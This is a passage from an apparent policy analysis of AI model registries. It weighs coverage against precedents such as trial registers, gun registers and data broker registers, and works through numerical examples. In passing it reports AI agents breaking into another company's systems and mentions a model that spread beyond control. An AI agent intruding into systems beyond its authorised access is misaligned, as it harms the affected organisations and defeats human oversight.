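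In this example, the register of developers has 97% risk-weighted coverage even though one of its models has spread beyond anyone's control. The office should therefore report coverage of developers and holders separately.

### Does registration separate careful actors from dangerous ones?

Hadfield and colleagues expect nearly everyone who registers to mean no harm. They argue that registration would therefore help reveal companies and individuals who are avoiding the rules and may deserve more attention from law enforcement.

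Clinical trials provide some support for this. *Clinical trial registration was associated with lower risk of bias* found that registered trials were more likely than unregistered ones to have sound methods on almost every measure. The result for selective outcome reporting was less certain because it depended on how the researchers treated trials with unclear information.

*Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of exercise programmes after knee replacement, found that trials registered in advance showed almost no benefit, with an average effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The average was 0.59 for unregistered trials and 0.67 for trials registered late, so late registration was no more reassuring than no registration. The difference may not come only from careful researchers choosing to register in advance. Advance registration could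 also have improved the trials by making it harder for researchers to change what they measured.

Sex offender registers in the United States provide evidence against the claim. *Does Failure to Register Matter?* describes several studies in which failing to register did not significantly predict new sex offences. The findings on other crimes are mixed. One study found that people who had failed to register were 64% more likely to have new convictions of any kind. The authorities knew who was supposed to register and could see exactly who was missing, but a missing registration was still a poor predictor of the sex offences the registers were meant to address.

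How much anyone can infer from a missing registration depends on how many harmless people also stay out. Take the thousand holders again, ten of whom would misuse the model and never register:

| Harmless holders who register | Holders missing from the register | Dangerous holders among the missing |
|---|---|---|
| 940 of 990 | 60 | 10 (17%) |
| 50 of 990 | 950 | 10 (about 1%) |

If most harmless holders register, a missing holder is about 17 times as likely to be dangerous as a holder picked at random, and investigators could realistically look into all 60. If few of them register, a missing holder is hardly more likely to be dangerous than any other, and investigators would waste nearly all their time on harmless people. The state gun registers had this problem because so many ordinary owners never registered.

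Even the favourable case requires a separate list of holders, since the register lists only those who have filed. In the two-list example, officials could investigate the 16 unregistered models on the independent list. The formula suggests that at least four more unregistered models exist, but officials cannot use it to identify them.

Developers also have ordinary reasons for staying out of a registry. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to save time or avoid further regulation, and neither motive suggests an intention to cause harm. Some developers, such as a start-up below New York's revenue threshold, have no duty to register. Registration also does not show that a company is careful. OpenAI would belong in any frontier registry, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

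The claim is therefore most convincing for large developers. Officials can list them independently, nearly all of them have good reasons to comply, and a refusal would be unusual enough to justify an inquiry. The claim is close to worthless for private copies of an open-weight model.

### Matching the precedents to AI

No single precedent fits every kind of developer or holder.

| AI case | Closest precedent | Main difference | Reasonable expectation |
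|---|---|---|---|
| A few large developers | Experienced clinical trial sponsors | Fewer companies, and officials know most of them | Nearly complete coverage, with some late filings |
| Small or foreign developers | Data brokers | Some have no local office or customers | Large gaps that shrink when officials search |
| Models used only internally | New York City's hiring-software law | Very few companies can train a frontier model | Unknown coverage, unless officials can inspect records |
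| Private copies | Assault weapon registers | Anyone can copy a file at almost no cost | Very low coverage |

Large AI developers, like experienced trial sponsors, have compliance staff, so New York should treat the absence of even one large developer from the registry as a serious failure.

For small developers, the data broker registers are a better guide. These developers may not know about the law, may believe that it doesn't cover them, or may expect nobody to check. Foreign developers are even harder to reach. One with no customers, staff or assets in the country has little reason to fear a fine, and is more like the overseas manufacturers of unauthorised e-cigarettes than an American data broker.

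The hiring-software law is a good comparison for internal models because, in both cases, an outsider who finds no filing cannot tell whether there was anything to file. But training a frontier model requires far more hardware than screening job applicants, so AI regulators could use chip and cloud records to narrow the search to a few companies.

The gun registers are the closest match for a register of private copies, but they probably overstate the coverage it would achieve, because a gun owner cannot copy a rifle. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads of its open-weight models in six months and over 300,000 models derived from them, according to Fortune (2026). Repeat downloads inflate the first figure, but it gives an idea of how many people a register of copies might have to reach. Software users may be less hostile to registration than gun owners, but that probably would not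 make up for how easily they could ignore it.

Open weights also limit how long good coverage of large developers remains useful. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months. If that gap persists, models running on private computers could have capabilities that only a few registered companies can offer today, even before those companies file their next annual reports.

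### What a partial registry can do

A registry with 60% coverage still serves its purposes for the 30 models in it. If six registered developers report using a training dataset that turns out to be flawed, officials can warn all six and share the warning with other governments, without knowing anything about the other 20 models.

A partial registry is much less useful for showing that something has not happened. If no registered developer reports training on data about dangerous viruses, an unregistered developer may still have done so. Officials should also treat the count of six as a minimum. Scaling it up to ten would assume that unregistered developers behave like registered ones, but developers that stay out may differ in the very behavior being counted.

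### How entries lose accuracy

A registry can also become less accurate without losing any entries. Suppose each technical description has a 5% chance of going out of date every month and developers correct it only when they renew. After six months without a renewal, 74% of the descriptions are still accurate, but after two years only 29% are. If the registry also covers only 80% of models, the government has accurate descriptions of 59% of all models after six months and 23% after two years.

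Contact details stay accurate for longer. If each had a 1% chance of going out of date each month, 79% would still be accurate after two years. A two-year renewal like New York's therefore suits company information better than descriptions of models. Entries should stay accurate for longer if developers also report material changes between renewals.

Coverage also falls over time if developers stop registering new models. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a worldwide registry that contained all 24 models above 10^26 operations at the end of 2026 and then received no new entries would have 51% coverage a year later. An office should therefore date every coverage figure and repeat the estimate at least once a year.
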